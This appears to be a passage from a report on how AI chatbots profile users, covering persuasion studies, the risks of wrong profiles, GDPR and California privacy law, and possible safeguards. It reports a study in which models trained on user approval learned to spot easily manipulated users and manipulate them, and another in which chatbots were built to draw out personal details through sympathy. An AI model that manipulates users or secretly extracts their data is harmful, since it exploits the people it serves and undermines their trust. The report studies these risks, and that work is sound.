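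If Ana asks the chatbot how it has profiled her, the answer may not help. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, every model retained the demographics that users had stated, but some didn't give them when asked. Even a strong model can also profile users inaccurately. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored slightly lower at inferring users' age than a rule that always chose the most common age group.

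### Profiling on purpose and as a by-product

A developer who wants to profile users can have a chatbot ask them for the information needed. Peters and colleagues showed that a chatbot told to work out people's personalities was much better at it than an ordinary assistant. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could also get people to reveal more about themselves. The study randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with four kinds of instructions. The first was an ordinary chatbot, the second asked openly for personal details, the third answered the user's question before asking, and the fourth also offered sympathy, reassurance and stories about other people.

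All three chatbots built to collect information obtained significantly more of it than the ordinary chatbot. More than 90% of their users disclosed something, compared with 24% of people who saw a voluntary form instead. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country. The open chatbot and the helpful one obtained more than the sympathetic one, but people found them intrusive. People trusted the sympathetic chatbot about as much as the ordinary one and saw it as the least risky of the three.

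The totals may understate how well the sympathetic chatbot worked, because the researchers counted false personal details as well as true ones. They confirmed that 40 participants had given false information, of whom 33 had used the open or helpful chatbots and only four had used the sympathetic one. People protect themselves when they notice a chatbot collecting information, and they seem to notice less when it is kind to them.

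Profiling can also develop when nobody intends it. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want encouragement and half want criticism. Each user approves of the kind of reply they want 80% of the time and of the other kind 20% of the time. A chatbot that treats everyone alike gets 50% approval. If it can guess a user's type with accuracy q, it gets

approval = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

Approval rises to 56% even when q is only 60%. Training that rewards approval will therefore strengthen whatever internal activity produces the guess, even if no engineer has asked for a profile or knows that one exists.

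Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated an extreme version of this profiling in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models on approval from simulated users, of whom as few as 2% were easy to manipulate. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving normally with the others. Real users may show weaker signs of being easy to manipulate than simulated ones.

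Real people's preferences also provide some evidence. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained ordinary reward models, which have no user vectors, on two datasets of human choices. They compared how accurately models predicted a choice with and without that choice in their training data. In one dataset, the gap was unusually large for people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised this trait through people's prompts and preferences. However, nearly everyone in that group came from a second round of recruitment, so the models may have learned something else about that round. In the other dataset, users' characteristics made only a modest difference.

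### Why weak predictions are still useful

Much of the evidence on inferring traits and values from text gives correlations of about .3 or less. That is too low for a trustworthy portrait of Ana, but a company can still use it to select a group of people. The same shrinkage applies to groups as to individuals. If predicted and true scores both follow a normal distribution, a selected group's average true score is its average predicted score times the correlation, with both measured in standard deviations from the mean.

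Suppose a company that sells burglar alarms wants to find people who care a lot about security. It ranks a million users by their predicted score for valuing security and selects the top tenth, whose predictions average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If predicted and true scores correlate at r = .3, the selected users' true scores average .3 × 1.755, or about 0.53 standard deviations above the mean.

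About 22% of the people selected are in the top tenth for how much they value security, compared with 10% of people selected at random. Nearly four in five of those selected are therefore not in the top tenth, and about 29% of all those selected care less about security than average. A wrong guess wastes one ad, but it could do the user much more harm if the company used the same ranking to set prices or decide whom to frighten.

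Companies may also use a profile to tailor their message, and the evidence on whether this works is mixed. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran Facebook ads that reached more than 3.5 million people. Ads matched to people's likely extraversion or openness brought up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones. But Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) point out in *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity* that Facebook's software influenced who saw each ad, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

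Experiments with language models have also had mixed results on whether personalization makes messages more persuasive. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had people's demographics, their odds of moving towards its position were 81% higher than with a human opponent. Without the demographics, its advantage was not statistically significant. But in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, a study of 8,587 people, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that tailoring political messages to each reader made no significant difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, a study of nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that personalization added less than one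 percentage point on average, and that training and prompting a model to be persuasive mattered much more.

The larger studies suggest that tailoring has a small effect in politics, and they mostly used information that people had supplied themselves. An inferred profile with a correlation of .3 would probably help less. A small effect can still be worth paying for across millions of people, and the burglar alarm company benefits from choosing its audience even if everyone in it sees the same ad.

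### When the profile is wrong

A wrong profile can make a chatbot less useful with no visible sign of an error. In the dashboard study, Llama 2 suggested dresses to a man who hadn't mentioned his gender. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male, and a woman asked why the chatbot had left hiking out of its suggestions for her. Averaged over the whole conversation, the dashboard was right 59% of the time for women and 70% for men.

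These participants could see the profile and compare answers, but ordinary users see only one answer. If Ana's chatbot assumes she has little money and leaves out the direct flights, she may book a slow journey and never learn there was a faster one. Her choice would then look like evidence that the assumption was correct.

Written memories can also reinforce an error. ChatGPT's notes overlapped more with a user's history when Dash and colleagues included earlier notes, which suggests that old notes may influence new ones. A mistaken note about Ana's family could lead the chatbot to misread her next request in the same way and write a second note that seems to confirm the first.

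Errors about a user's intentions may be more serious. Holmov and colleagues found that changing a model's belief about why someone was asking could change whether it refused the same request. A model could refuse a nurse who asks about dangerous doses because her earlier messages made her seem suspicious, but answer someone who knows how to appear harmless.

An accurate profile can do harm too. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) distinguishes what a system infers about a person from what its behaviour reveals to others. If Ana shares a laptop with her parents, a chatbot that keeps suggesting flats far from Leeds could reveal plans she hasn't told them about.

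### Advertising and the law

AI companies have begun to use conversations for advertising. In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalize content and ads in most countries. It promised not to use conversations about sensitive subjects, such as religion, politics or health, to choose ads. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and to let users turn off personalized ads.

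A company can keep both promises and still profile its users. A request for halal recipes is about cooking, but it also suggests the user's religion. And an advertiser doesn't need to read Ana's messages if the company that has them can pick her as a suitable customer.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on such practices. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their preferences, interests or behaviour. An inference about Ana's values would fit that definition even if it were wrong. A company may profile people under the GDPR, but it needs a legal basis, must tell people how it uses their data, and must give them a copy on request. People can demand corrections and refuse profiling for direct marketing. Stricter rules cover fully automated decisions with serious effects, such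 as refusing someone a loan.

The GDPR also restricts the use of data that reveal sensitive facts, including political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health and sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this category broadly in case C-184/20 (2022). A Lithuanian ethics commission had published officials' mandatory declarations of interests online, including the names of their partners. The Court ruled that a partner's name was sensitive because it could indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. In case C-21/23 (2024), it ruled that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy were health data, even though a customer might be buying for someone else.

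By the same reasoning, an uncertain inference about religion could count as sensitive data. A company would find it hard to argue that a vector like the one in *VISTA*, whose main direction is religious traditionalism, contains no sensitive data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a limited exception for sensitive data that remain in AI systems after developers have tried to keep them out.

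California's privacy law is more explicit about inferences. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, behaviour or attitudes. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people have a right to see the inferences a business has made about them, including those it generated internally. Businesses don't have to reveal how they made the inferences. Since 2025, the law has also specified that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems that can output it. People can ask businesses to limit their use of sensitive information, but only if it was collected to infer their characteristics.

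These rights work best for written memories, which a company can show to the user. A copy of Ana's user vector would be a row of numbers that she couldn't interpret or correct. A model's internal representation of her during a chat may last only seconds, and a company that has never trained probes on the model may not know what that representation contains.

### Which safeguards would help

Letting people see and edit their profiles is the most direct remedy for secrecy. Participants in the dashboard study strongly wanted to see the chatbot's profile of them (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to control it (6.0), although some found it uncomfortable to look at. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a more ambitious, untested design called Latent Mirror. It would let users ask what a system has inferred about their habits, trace the answer to the system's internal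 activity, and suppress assumptions they don't want it to use.

A readable profile isn't necessarily accurate, and people are poor at spotting vague descriptions that would fit anyone. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) compared descriptions built from users' choices with what the same users had said they wanted from a chatbot. For descriptions built with the largest model, a language model acting as judge rated 56% of the pairs a strong match. It still rated 46% to 47% a strong match when the descriptions were paired with random users. Ana could therefore approve such a description even if it captured little about her.

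An edit also has to apply to every copy of the profile. If Ana deletes the note about family dinners, her user vector stays the same, and the model can make the same inference the next time she mentions her parents.

Companies could try to prevent sensitive inferences altogether, but instructing a model not to make them may not be enough. Yan and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore demographics sometimes increased stereotyping. Removing the relevant signal from the model's internal activity worked at least as well in the three smaller models they tested, but removing one characteristic's influence without affecting others worked only for some models and characteristics. For user vectors, Feng and colleagues developed a training method that makes different groups' vectors look alike. With this method, their classifier did no better than chance at identifying gender in the film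 data. Across all their datasets, the quality of the recommendations fell by about 6%.

Users can also give the system less personal information. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword requests so that they reveal less about the sender. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a question about strategies for quitting. They report that more than 94% of the reworded requests prevented a sensitive attribution. But good advice sometimes depends on personal details. A chatbot can't warn someone about their medication if the rewording has removed any mention of it.

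An expiry date would suit information about people's circumstances better than information about their values, because values change slowly while the circumstances behind a message can change in weeks. If Ana is skipping dinners because she works nights until March, a note about it will be misleading by April. Any vector fitted to a user's messages needs to expire too, because a company that deletes the messages but keeps the vector still has what it inferred from them, without the evidence.

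Storing the profile on the user's device keeps it out of the company's records. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a system in which a server drafts a reply and a smaller model on the device personalizes it. The server still sees the request, so the paper also tests how well another model could guess the user's attributes from what the server sees. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) hides which of two replies a person preferred, but it also leaves the prompts exposed because it treats them as public, and they may reveal more about the person than the preferences do.

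A system's behaviour may reveal a user's profile even when nobody else can open it. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that deal with other people on a user's behalf. The researchers found that an outsider could use an agent's choices to work out some of what it had stored, without access to its records. An agent that always books vegetarian restaurants reveals its user's diet. Filtering the agent's replies left much of this information exposed, and stricter controls made the agent less useful.

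Independent audits can check whether these protections work, but each kind of profile needs a different test. Dash and colleagues used donated chat histories to compare ChatGPT's memories with OpenAI's policy. To test user vectors, a company could recruit volunteers who state their age, religion and politics and fill in the PVQ-RR, then let outside researchers test how much of this they can infer from the vectors. To test a model's picture of the user, researchers can send it pairs of conversations that differ in one hint about the user and compare the replies. They can do this with any public chatbot without the company's help, but they would need many pairs to separate the effect of the hint from ordinary variation in the replies.
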